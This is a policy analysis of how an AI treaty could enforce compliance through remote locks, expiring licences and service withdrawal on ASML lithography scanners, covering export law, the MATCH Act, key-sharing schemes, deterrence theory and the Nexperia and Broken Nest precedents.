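Delaying chip production delays a breakout only if the state needs those chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate that China already has the equivalent of at least 558,000 H100s. The estimate rises to 2.8 million if only 20 per cent of the chips are in use at any time.

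Suppose the state has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s and memory is no obstacle. At the yield used above, uninterrupted fabs would add about 229,000 a month. If the state needed 1 million more, it would have them in 4.4 months, or in 11.4 months with a six-month lock and no service. The lock causes most of the delay for a modest target like this. For an ambitious target, the parts shortage matters more. Uninterrupted fabs would take 17.5 months to add 4 million. With service withdrawn and substitutes keeping 40 per cent of the scanners running, they would take a little over two years. Without substitutes, the scanners would wear out after the fabs had added only about 2.7 million.

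Software progress shortens the delay, because AI developers keep learning to get the same results from less computing power. Suppose, again for illustration, that the amount needed halves every eight months. A state that needed 6.8 million H100s on the day it withdrew, but had only 2.8 million, would have enough after about ten months even if it made no more. With uninterrupted fabs, it would have enough after just under six months. With the six-month lock and service withdrawal, it would take about eight and a half. The lock and service withdrawal together would therefore delay the state by around two and a half months, and even a lock that nobody ever broke would delay it by only about four and a half.

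If the requirement halved every four months, an unbreakable lock would cause a delay of about a month and a half. Fast progress therefore shortens the delay from disablement, but it also makes each month of delay matter more, as in Gan's example of two rivals in a pause.

The value of a two- or three-month delay depends on what the other members can do with it. They could restart their own chip clusters, if they had kept them. Nvidia alone makes the equivalent of nearly 2 million H100s a month, so even a short delay could put them far ahead, but this would start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. They could also use the time to bargain with the departing state, whose government would have just learned how few of its scanners worked. But if they needed the time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, a few months would probably not be enough, and they would have to rely on the parts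 shortage to keep the departing state's stock of chips small for years.

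## Who could order a shutdown

Several governments can already forbid ASML to send scanners, parts or software to a country. None seems to have a law written to let it order the company to disable a scanner that a customer has bought and installed. An AI agreement would have to create that power, or rely on a lock that stops the scanner when someone withholds something it needs to keep running.

### Withholding help and disabling a machine

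If ASML declines to ship a spare part, it may be breaking its contract with the customer, but these contracts commonly excuse the supplier when a government forbids delivery. Export-control laws consist mostly of such prohibitions. A fab that is refused a part still has its scanner and can look for the part elsewhere.

A shutdown command interferes with someone else's property. American law makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and Dutch and Chinese law contain similar offences. ASML would need either the owner's advance permission in a contract or a statute that overrides the ordinary law. A Dutch statute would protect the company from prosecution in the Netherlands, but not in the withdrawing state, where many of its employees may live.

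Whether a shutdown is deliberate also affects who pays for it. ASML's standard terms exclude claims for lost production, but courts in many countries, including the Netherlands, generally refuse to apply such exclusions to deliberate harm. The terms might therefore not protect ASML after an intentional shutdown as they would after an accident. The claims could be very large. Replacing the 270 ASML scanners in China that can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips would cost about $24 billion at $90 million each, although many are old and worth less.

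An expiring licence is easier to justify because the vendor only has to withhold the next licence file. Governments can already forbid vendors from supplying software. A customer could still argue that a lock it never agreed to was unlawful from the start, so the vendor would need the customer's consent when it installed the lock.

### ASML on its own

ASML does not need a government order to refuse new sales, let service contracts expire or decline to offer upgrades. Its standard terms give it little right to do more on its own.

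ASML could add a clause to its contracts in which the customer accepts a shutdown after a defined event, such as its government's notice of withdrawal from the agreement. The customer would then have authorised the command, which would remove much of the criminal-law problem. ASML could include the clause in new sales and add it for old machines when their service contracts are renewed. A withdrawing state could declare the clause void, but courts elsewhere, where ASML has most of its assets, might still enforce it.

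### Dutch licences in 2026

The Dutch government has the most direct legal control over ASML's exports. EU law lets a member state require export licences, for reasons of public security, for goods that are not on the common European control list. The Netherlands has used this power since September 2023 for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners. It added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i a year later, and some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025.

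The 2024 change also gave the Dutch government back control over export licences for the two older models. The United States had claimed authority over them because they contain American parts, but its rules made an exception where the exporting country had its own licence requirement. The Netherlands met that condition by adding the models to its list.

Under the licence requirement, the ministry can approve exports to one customer and refuse them to another, and it can revoke a licence it has already granted. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newest immersion models, which affected a few Chinese customers. The Netherlands could probably stop exports of any model on its list to a withdrawing state within days.

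The controls also extend to machines already in China. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the government might let some of ASML's service and parts licences lapse, which implies that the company needs permission to maintain these machines, at least the restricted models. ASML was still servicing advanced Chinese fabs in 2026, so the government has presumably kept granting permission. European law treats sending controlled software abroad over a network as an export, so remote updates, like parts, can need a licence.

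Work done inside China is harder for the Dutch government to control. If a Chinese engineer at ASML's Chinese subsidiary fits a part that is already in a Chinese warehouse, nothing leaves the Netherlands. European rules on technical assistance mainly cover help from people and companies based in the EU, and only for certain uses, such as weapons. The Dutch government could press ASML's head office to stop the subsidiary's work, but an explicit law would give it a stronger legal position.

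None of these powers lets the government order a shutdown. The closest may be the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that the Dutch government used in 2025 to intervene at the chipmaker Nexperia. The act is meant to keep goods available in a crisis, so using it to disable scanners abroad would greatly stretch its purpose. The Netherlands would almost certainly need a new statute specifying which event would trigger a shutdown, which official would order it and what compensation ASML would receive.

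### The European Union

The EU writes the common rules on exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences. The European Commission can't revoke ASML's.

Sanctions give the EU more power. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned both the sale of listed equipment and technical assistance with it. The sanctions also bar Russian parties from enforcing claims over contracts that the measures disrupted. A similar rule would protect ASML, at least in European courts. But sanctions need the consent of all 27 members, so one country with a large Chinese investment could delay them. An order to disable scanners would also be new, because sanctions prohibit companies from doing things rather than require them to act.

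The EU could also prevent a shutdown. Its blocking statute lists certain foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them, and forbids European companies from complying with them. The EU extended the statute in 2018 after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored sanctions. If the United States ordered ASML to stop serving a customer and the EU added the American law to the list, ASML would have to break one law or the other.

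### American control over Dutch machines

The United States can control a machine built in the Netherlands because American technology went into it. The Foreign Direct Product Rule works in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department asks whether American software or technology was used to make the foreign product, or to make the plant or a major component of the plant that produced it.
2. It asks whether the product is going to a destination, customer or use that the rule covers.
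3. If both answers are yes, the product falls under American export law, and the foreign company needs an American licence to ship it.

A separate test depends on the product's American content, which must normally exceed a threshold, often 25 per cent of the product's value. The government has set that threshold at zero for some chipmaking tools. Since December 2024 the United States has applied the product rule to many such tools but exempted those from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. It could remove the exemption by regulation.

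Since October 2022, American law has also required American citizens and residents, wherever they work, to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

The United States may have the most leverage through Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary. The Commerce Department could let Cymer ship lasers to the Netherlands only if neither the lasers nor any scanners containing them went to a given country. ASML would have to comply or find another supplier. It could buy lasers from Gigaphoton for some DUV models, but no company other than Cymer sells an EUV light source for production use.

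To have scanners disabled, a president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which in an emergency lets the president "direct and compel" dealings in foreign-owned property under American jurisdiction. Cymer, which supplies the lasers, is under American jurisdiction even though a scanner in Shanghai is not, and a scanner stops when its laser does. No one has tested whether the act would support such an order, and nobody has reported that Cymer can disable a laser remotely.

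### The MATCH Act as introduced

Congress has been trying to make U.S. controls on chipmaking tools stricter and harder for a president to relax. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a bill of the same name, S. 4281, on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026). Both bills have bipartisan support.

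Under both bills, American officials would have 60 days to list the tools and fabs that matter most. Meanwhile, they would ask the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, they would have to report which countries had done so. The United States would then extend its controls to tools from any country that hadn't. Officials could postpone this extension once, by up to 90 days.

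The House bill covers every immersion DUV scanner, whatever its overlay. It would also extend American jurisdiction to any foreign product that has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern chip meets that description, so even a spare circuit board from ASML's headquarters would come under American law.

The main provision for machines already installed would require a licence to service covered equipment at a listed fab, and officials would follow a policy of denying it. The list would include fabs that make advanced chips in China, along with any facility ever owned or controlled by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong. Servicing includes calibration, repair, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, and "updating software or firmware".

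Under that definition, an update that shut down a scanner would count as servicing, so ASML would need an American licence to send it. It would also need one to install a software licence that expires. A government that wanted a lock on China's scanners would have to have it installed before such a ban took effect, or write an exception into the ban.

Both bills exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. ASML could keep servicing these fabs, so they would have good scanners and fresh parts if China left an AI agreement and seized them. The exemption would end when the owner changed, but China would already have the machines.

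Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* considers the transfer of authority to Congress the biggest change. The Commerce Department can now tighten or loosen its rules without a vote, whereas relaxing a statute takes another act of Congress. That would make a service ban more dependable and less useful for bargaining. If ASML had already stopped servicing Chinese fabs, the members of an AI agreement could not threaten to withdraw its help, and a president who wanted to restore service as a reward for joining might need Congress to agree first. (The House bill would expire after five years.)

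### The House amendment

By mid-April Baumgartner had prepared a milder version. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the original had alarmed industry and that the new draft dropped many of its restrictions. That draft, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept the nationwide limits on immersion scanners but changed the deadline and the treatment of servicing.

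| Provision | Bills as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Sales of covered tools to China | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed fabs | licence, with policy of denial | licence, no policy of denial |

The change to servicing matters more for an AI agreement than the longer deadline because case-by-case licences could preserve the threat of losing service. The United States could let ASML maintain Chinese scanners while China complied and refuse permission if China withdrew.

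The substitute is also clearer about how Washington would enforce its rules on a Dutch company. It lists deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers among the parts officials should consider as chokepoints, and it allows them to control a foreign tool by restricting the use of its American components. For servicing, it cites General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars anyone from servicing or otherwise dealing with an item they know is connected with an export violation. The Commerce Department would also write to the toolmakers' chief executives to explain their obligations and the penalties.

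Neither version orders anyone to disable a scanner. Both set the rules for goods and help that a company has yet to supply.

### The defence bill and the European response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June Baumgartner offered a version with the 240-day deadline as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

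*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate managers of the defence bill planned to include the act in a package of amendments. American Compass describes the Senate text as stronger than the version the House committee approved. The two chambers were still reconciling their defence bills in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In late November they were still negotiating whether to attach the act, and on 5 December it remained a proposal.

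The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act for months. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion, but the foreign ministry objects mainly on principle. It holds that each country sets its own export rules, and it called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML's finance chief argues that limits on sales would speed up Chinese toolmaking.

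On 26 November Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if Congress passed it, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Parliament backed ASML (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026). The European Commission and several large EU countries then backed the Dutch, and Brussels began preparing for a possible trade confrontation (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026). Most recently, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

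The Dutch still cooperate with America in some ways. In June, while lobbying against the bill in Washington, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, writes that the cabinet wanted to convince Congress that the existing limits were enough by looking like a reliable partner. The government also waited to sign until the European Commission could do so on the same day.

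The dispute suggests that the Netherlands would resist a shutdown that Washington ordered alone. It might accept one under an agreement it had joined and that gave it a say, because the objection about sovereignty would mostly disappear. The commercial objection would remain unless the members paid ASML for its losses.

### A withdrawing state other than China

The MATCH Act would do almost nothing if South Korea or Taiwan left an AI agreement. The House bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and lets the secretary of state add countries only from an American arms-embargo list. No other country on that list has an advanced chip industry. The Dutch rules would be more useful, because they require a licence for exports to any country outside the EU. ASML could also use its reported remote shutoff on EUV machines in South Korea and Taiwan.

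The Netherlands could not use its export law to cut off Intel's plant in Ireland, which has EUV scanners, because goods move between EU member states largely without export licences. The agreement would need a separate legal basis to do so.

If Japan withdrew, Nikon, which is under Japanese jurisdiction, would presumably keep its own machines running, so ASML could disable only part of the country's lithography.

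The United States would be the hardest country to stop from leaving an agreement. If the Dutch government refused to license parts for American fabs, Washington could forbid Cymer to supply ASML and hold back the modules ASML makes in Connecticut. Within months, ASML might be unable to build EUV scanners for anyone, or to maintain many of those in Europe and Asia. Washington could also withhold tools made by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which nearly every advanced fab uses. South Korea and Taiwan are among ASML's biggest customers and could threaten its revenue, but they couldn't stop it from making scanners.

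American officials could also get access to ASML's engineers and spare parts in the United States, and to Cymer's designs. An agreement meant to bind the United States as tightly as China would therefore have to address the laser as well as the scanner. Members could store spare light sources outside the United States, pay for a second supplier, or put any lock on Cymer's equipment under joint control. Storing spares would be easiest, but it would help only until they ran out.

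### What an agreement would have to authorise

No international body can currently order a scanner shut down. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state, but China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. The Council therefore could not sanction the United States or China, the two states most able to make AI chips for themselves, without that state's consent.

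A treaty could create the power to order a shutdown. Each member would agree that the others may disable scanners on its soil under stated conditions, and would pass laws requiring its fabs to accept the lock. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would pass laws requiring their toolmakers to operate the lock and protecting them from legal claims for doing so.

A state that follows the treaty's withdrawal clause, giving proper notice and waiting out the period, has violated no obligation. The other members therefore couldn't justify a shutdown as a countermeasure, which international law allows only against a state that has violated its obligations. Once the treaty has ended for that state, its consent to a shutdown has probably ended too, unless the text says otherwise. The safest course is to have the lock take effect during the twelve-month notice period, while the treaty still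 binds everyone. Scher and colleagues' draft already requires a departing state to give up or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment in that period, and a lock would let the other members disable the equipment if the state refused.

### One key or several

The simplest arrangement gives the decision to one government, most naturally the Dutch. That government could act within hours of a withdrawal. But a small country would come under extreme pressure from both sides, and every fab owner in the world would depend on the judgement of one cabinet. If the United States held the power instead, other states would fear its use in a trade dispute, and few would accept a lock on those terms.

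Alternatively, the agreement could divide the signing key so that several parties must act together. Suppose there are five key-holders, each of which would approve a justified shutdown 90 per cent of the time and an unjustified one 10 per cent of the time. If k signatures are enough, the chance of a shutdown is

P = Σ C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5

where p is each holder's chance of signing and C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from five.

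| Rule | Justified shutdown goes ahead | Unjustified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One holder decides | 90% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

The calculation that favors three of five over a single holder in both respects assumes that the holders decide independently, and governments don't. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States held three of the five keys, they could shut down China's fabs whenever the United States persuaded the other two. If the rule also required a signature from China's side, China could block any shutdown aimed at itself, and the United States could do the same if the rule required a signature from its side. Excluding the accused state from the vote doesn't help much if its allies hold keys.

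Neutral countries could hold the deciding keys, though both blocs would court and threaten them. I doubt any distribution of keys would fully satisfy both the United States and China. Even under a workable one, each would probably worry a little that a wrongful shutdown might happen and that a rightful one might not.

An expiring licence reverses the effect of the voting rule, because the holders sign to keep the scanner running. If each renewal needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 holders can stop the machine by not signing, which means three holders under a three-of-five rule. Requiring all five signatures would be the most dangerous rule instead of the most cautious, because any one holder could stop a country's fabs by doing nothing.

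### Automatic expiry

A third arrangement takes most of the decision away from politicians. An office set up under the agreement would renew every licence routinely until a defined event occurred, and then stop. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked somewhat like this. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid, which weakened the sanctions because governments have to enforce them. A scanner would stop when its licence expired, whether or not Russia and China accepted the finding.

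A notice of withdrawal is the easiest trigger for a shutdown, because nobody can dispute that it has happened. A secret breach is easier to dispute. If inspectors found a fab making unreported AI chips, for example, the owner might blame a clerical error. For such cases the agreement could require a finding by a technical panel and a short period for appeal. If the appeal took 30 days and the current licences ran for another 30 days after that, fabs making 20,000 advanced wafers a month could make 40,000 more before they stopped. That delay is acceptable if it prevents a mistaken shutdown. If the members instead began negotiating only after a breach, and took 240 days as in the House substitute, the fabs could make about 158,000.

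At a thousand euros a minute for each idle machine, wrongly stopping 343 immersion scanners for a week would cost about €3.5 billion. The treaty office could issue emergency licences, each valid for a few days, so fabs could restart while a panel reviewed a disputed finding. It would also need a fund to compensate owners after a wrongful shutdown. However, a state that had decided to leave would use every appeal and emergency licence to keep its scanners printing, so these protections should not apply once it had given notice of withdrawal.

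The best of these arrangements seems to be for licences to expire automatically when a state gives notice that it is leaving, with a panel to rule on disputed breaches. The shutdown would be quick after a formal notice, and the panel would have time to hear arguments in disputed cases. The arrangement would still depend on the vendors' host governments, since a Dutch cabinet could order ASML to keep issuing licences to a friendly state. Splitting the key between the treaty office and several governments would make that harder. The members would also have to pass the necessary laws before the agreement took effect. If a parliament began debating them only after a state gave notice, that state's fabs would have months to stock up on parts and study the lock.

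## Whether the threat would be believed

Even with the laws in place, the power to disable scanners would deter a government only if it expected the other members to use that power and expected to be worse off when they did. The American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat loses its purpose once it has failed to deter, so if carrying it out would also hurt the side that made it, that side is tempted not to. It can overcome this temptation by committing itself in advance, ideally so that the response follows without a new decision. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who threaten in public and then retreat lose standing at home, so a rival has more reason to believe a public threat than a private one.

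A state weighing withdrawal would want to know whether the other parties can disable its scanners, whether they could bear the consequences, and what they would lose by backing down. Schelling insisted that a threat must come with a promise not to punish a government that complies, because a government that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply.

Suppose a state would gain B by leaving if nobody touched its scanners, and would lose C if the others disabled them. It puts the chance of a shutdown at p if it leaves and q if it stays. Leaving is then worth B − pC and staying is worth −qC, so the threat deters the state when

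(p − q) × C > B

Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a deterrent's effectiveness as a matter of severity and credibility. Here, severity is C, the harm a shutdown would do to a state, and credibility is p, the state's estimate of the chance of a shutdown if it leaves the agreement. Schelling's promise, that a state which complies will be spared, adds q, its estimate of the chance of a shutdown even if it stays. The threat deters any state that would gain less than (p − q) × C by leaving. If C is 100, p is 60 per cent and q is 10 per cent, that threshold is 50. Raising q by 20 percentage points lowers the threshold to 30, and so does lowering p by the same amount.

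### What a prepared state would lose

In the earlier model of delay, fabs that could make 240,000 advanced wafers in the first year would make 152,000 if they lost service, and 94,000 if a lock also stopped their scanners for six months. If a government were certain of losing service but gave the lock only an even chance of working, it would expect its fabs to make 123,000 wafers, which is 117,000 fewer than the full 240,000. The loss of service would account for 88,000 of those lost wafers and the lock for only 29,000.

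Those figures assume that the state has done nothing to prepare. It could disconnect its scanners, stockpile parts and hire the vendors' local engineers before it gave notice, and the same model gives a rough idea of how much that would help:

| Preparation | Wafers in first year | Wafers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94,000 | 146,000 |
| Six months of parts | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Six months of parts, lock broken in three months | 173,000 | 67,000 |
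| Six months of parts, lock removed before departure | 214,000 | 26,000 |

A well-prepared state would lose about a tenth of its first year's output instead of three-fifths. It would lose an even smaller share of its AI chips if it gave them priority on the scanners that still worked.

The other members might detect some of a state's preparations for a shutdown. ASML would notice if scanners stopped sending data, and inspectors could count spare laser chambers. But a fab that depends on one foreign supplier has ordinary reasons to keep spares, and it would have more if it feared a wrongful shutdown. If members responded to a suspicious stockpile by disabling the machines, they might drive out a state that had meant to stay. An agreement could prevent some disputes over stockpiles by capping spare parts from the start, for example at three months' normal use, so that a larger stock would clearly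 be a breach. But it would have little power to stop a fab from recruiting engineers with better pay.

### An ability nobody has demonstrated

A remote shutoff can deter a government only if the government knows about it, and a government may dismiss one that it knows about only from the press. Beijing's public evidence for a shutoff is the anonymously sourced Bloomberg story in TechCentral, which covers only EUV scanners. The story gave Chinese fabs a reason to search their DUV scanners for something similar, but their government has little reason to believe they would find it. ASML may therefore have suffered some of the drawbacks of disclosure without gaining the deterrent effect.

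A demonstration would make the ability to disable the machines remotely more believable, but if the shutoff relies on a hidden function, the demonstration would also help engineers find and remove it. Fab operators who had seen one scanner shut down remotely would probably disconnect the rest from the network.

An expiring licence avoids most of this problem because its security depends on a signing key and tamper-resistant hardware rather than on a secret design. The members could publish how it works. Once a year, in front of inspectors, they could let the licence lapse on one scanner in each country and then restart the machine. That would prove that the lock stops a scanner when nobody has tampered with it, but not that it would withstand six months of attack by a state's best engineers. The members could hire their own teams to attack the lock, but publishing the full results would help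 the state they wanted to deter defeat it.

A threat to withdraw service needs no demonstration, because foreign engineers have already walked out of Chinese plants. Taiwan's government has publicly relied on supplier withdrawal too. In October 2022, Taiwan News reported that Chen Ming-tong, the head of the National Security Bureau, had denied any plan to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Chen said that cutting off suppliers such as ASML would be enough to keep China from benefiting from the fabs. Beijing may well doubt, however, that losing vendors would stop a fab, since the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC kept operating after its American suppliers withdrew.

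### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

ASML would lose one of its largest markets by carrying out the threat. Some allied toolmakers earn as much as a quarter of their income from servicing tools in China, according to ChinaTalk. Customers elsewhere would also see that ASML could stop their machines. China would probably retaliate. In April 2026 it adopted rules that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

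The Netherlands has already had a dispute of this kind. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. The Dutch government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A week after the order, an Amsterdam court, acting separately at the request of some of Nexperia's board members, suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's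 shares under a trustee.

China responded within days, halting exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Carmakers in several countries use these chips, and many soon warned that their supplies were running low. Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025).

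A trade deal between Washington and Beijing, rather than any Dutch action, brought relief. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that chips began leaving China again in early November, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. On 19 November, 50 days after he invoked the act, Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* reports that he warned his powers could return if supplies faltered.

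Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into mismanagement and kept Zhang suspended. In November it found that Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese arm had undermined its rulings, and ordered them to stop interfering in the business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no legal effect in China. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at €300 million.

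By then Nexperia had split in practice. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant and blocked its access to company data. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026), from a Chinese state news site, describes how the Chinese arm set up its own systems, signed contracts with domestic wafer suppliers and moved to larger wafers. In August the Chinese arm's chief executive said that, after less than 11 months, it could make its chips almost entirely from local sources. A Chinese court froze $318 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia, with yearly revenue of about $2 billion, booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, as Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off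 losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports.

The Dutch government used an untested law against a Chinese owner and accepted the risk of a quarrel with Beijing, but it was less willing to persist once the quarrel reached the car industry. Karremans could reasonably relent when chips were moving again, since he had invoked the act to protect Europe's supply and China had eased its export halt first. But Beijing saw the order suspended after seven weeks and would probably expect something similar if the Dutch took part in a shutdown. If fabs that made 20,000 advanced wafers a month were locked and the Dutch relented after 50 days, China would lose about 33,000 wafers.

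The case also gives little support to Fearon's argument about public threats, at least in Dutch politics. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025), members of parliament criticised Karremans for telling the Guardian that he "would do it all again" shortly before he suspended the order. He conceded that the interview had worked out badly. It seems to have caused him at least as much trouble as suspending the order did, so a Dutch minister's public vow to stop China's scanners might do little to convince Beijing.

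The judges held out longer than the minister, probably because they did not have to worry about car factories and had nothing to bargain with. This is a reason to use a licence that expires automatically, which would take the decision away from a cabinet. The expiry would also take effect in China, whereas Wingtech could dismiss the court's orders there as void.

After a shutdown, ASML could lose control of its Chinese subsidiary, just as Nexperia lost control of its five, and the withdrawing state would gain an organisation experienced in maintaining scanners. But that organisation would need parts that no Chinese firm is yet known to make, whereas Nexperia's Chinese arm needed ordinary wafers, which Chinese firms could supply.

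### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

If the Dutch hesitated, Washington might try to give the order itself. ChinaTalk describes a similar attempt in 1982, when the Reagan administration responded to a crisis in Poland by ordering American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline that was to carry Soviet gas to western Europe. There was little consultation. European governments sympathised over Poland but were outraged that Washington claimed authority over companies on their soil, and they told the companies to carry on. The administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

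A Dutch cabinet could likewise tell ASML to keep servicing scanners or issuing licences. Beijing can already see that the allies disagree. In November 2026 Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said of the MATCH Act that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily Online, which has an interest in publicising the split.

ChinaTalk's analyst thinks the comparison with the 1982 pipeline sanctions is limited. American officials have been negotiating over chipmaking tools for years, and the tool controls mainly threaten the income of a few companies, whereas European governments regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy security. An AI agreement would differ even more from the 1982 case if the Netherlands had helped to write it. The pipeline sanctions are strong evidence against a threat that depends on one ally obeying another, but much weaker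 evidence against one the allies make together.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The closest debate about threatening to make fabs unusable concerns Taiwan. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in an American military journal, argued that the United States could no longer count on defeating a Chinese invasion and should instead make Taiwan not worth conquering. It proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs, on which Chinese industry depended heavily, and perhaps aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland.

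"Broken Nest", a 2021 paper by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris on deterring China from invading Taiwan, acknowledges that Beijing might not believe Taiwan would destroy its own most valuable industry. It proposes an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, an early public commitment (citing Fearon), and plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers. It cites Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded as a precedent. It also recommends that Washington reassure Beijing that it would not support Taiwan's independence, so that China would give up less by not invading.

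Most of the replies were sceptical. Eric Chan, an analyst with the US Air Force, objected that losing some chip plants would be trivial next to the other losses of a war. Cliff (2022), in a podcast also called *Broken Nest*, largely agreed, noting that China would risk more than $600 billion a year in exports to the United States and Japan alone. Cliff added that a government isn't a single person weighing gains and losses, and that China's leaders might accept almost any loss for Taiwan because their hold on power partly depends on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points out that China wanted Taiwan long before it had any chip plants, and that talk of blowing them up helps Chinese propaganda. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* observes that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced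 chips.

A threat is hard to believe when the country it is supposed to protect publicly rejects it. In 2023, an American congressman suggested that the United States should warn China it would blow up TSMC. Taiwan's defence minister responded that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported.

The main objection to "Broken Nest" is much weaker for a state that leaves an AI agreement. An invader of Taiwan mainly wants the island, with the fabs as a bonus. A state leaving the agreement to build up its AI wants the chips, so disabling its lithography machines would reduce what it gains by leaving. It also wouldn't be fighting a war, so the shutdown could be one of the largest losses it faces. Taiwan would have to destroy its own fabs, whereas the agreement's members would be disabling another state's machines and could switch them back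 on if that state returned. That makes the threat easier to carry out and leaves the members something to bargain with afterwards.

In other ways a treaty withdrawal is the harder case. The fabs' own engineers would be trying to undo the shutdown, and a software lock, unlike an explosion, is reversible. Cliff's doubt about rational calculation also applies. If leaders came to believe that their country's survival or their own depended on advanced AI, B might be so large that no believable loss of wafers would outweigh it.

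### The promise to states that comply

McKinney and Harris paired their threat with reassurance, and a threat to lock scanners would need reassurance too. A government that let foreigners put a lock on its scanners would want assurance that it would keep getting licences, parts and repairs as long as it kept to the agreement.

China has reason to doubt such a promise. According to ChinaTalk, the Biden administration revised its chip controls every year from October 2022, and the Trump administration then considered relaxing them. Chinese fabs' access to foreign tools has therefore changed with American politics as well as with their own conduct. If the members used the lock even once in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, every other state would raise its estimate of q.

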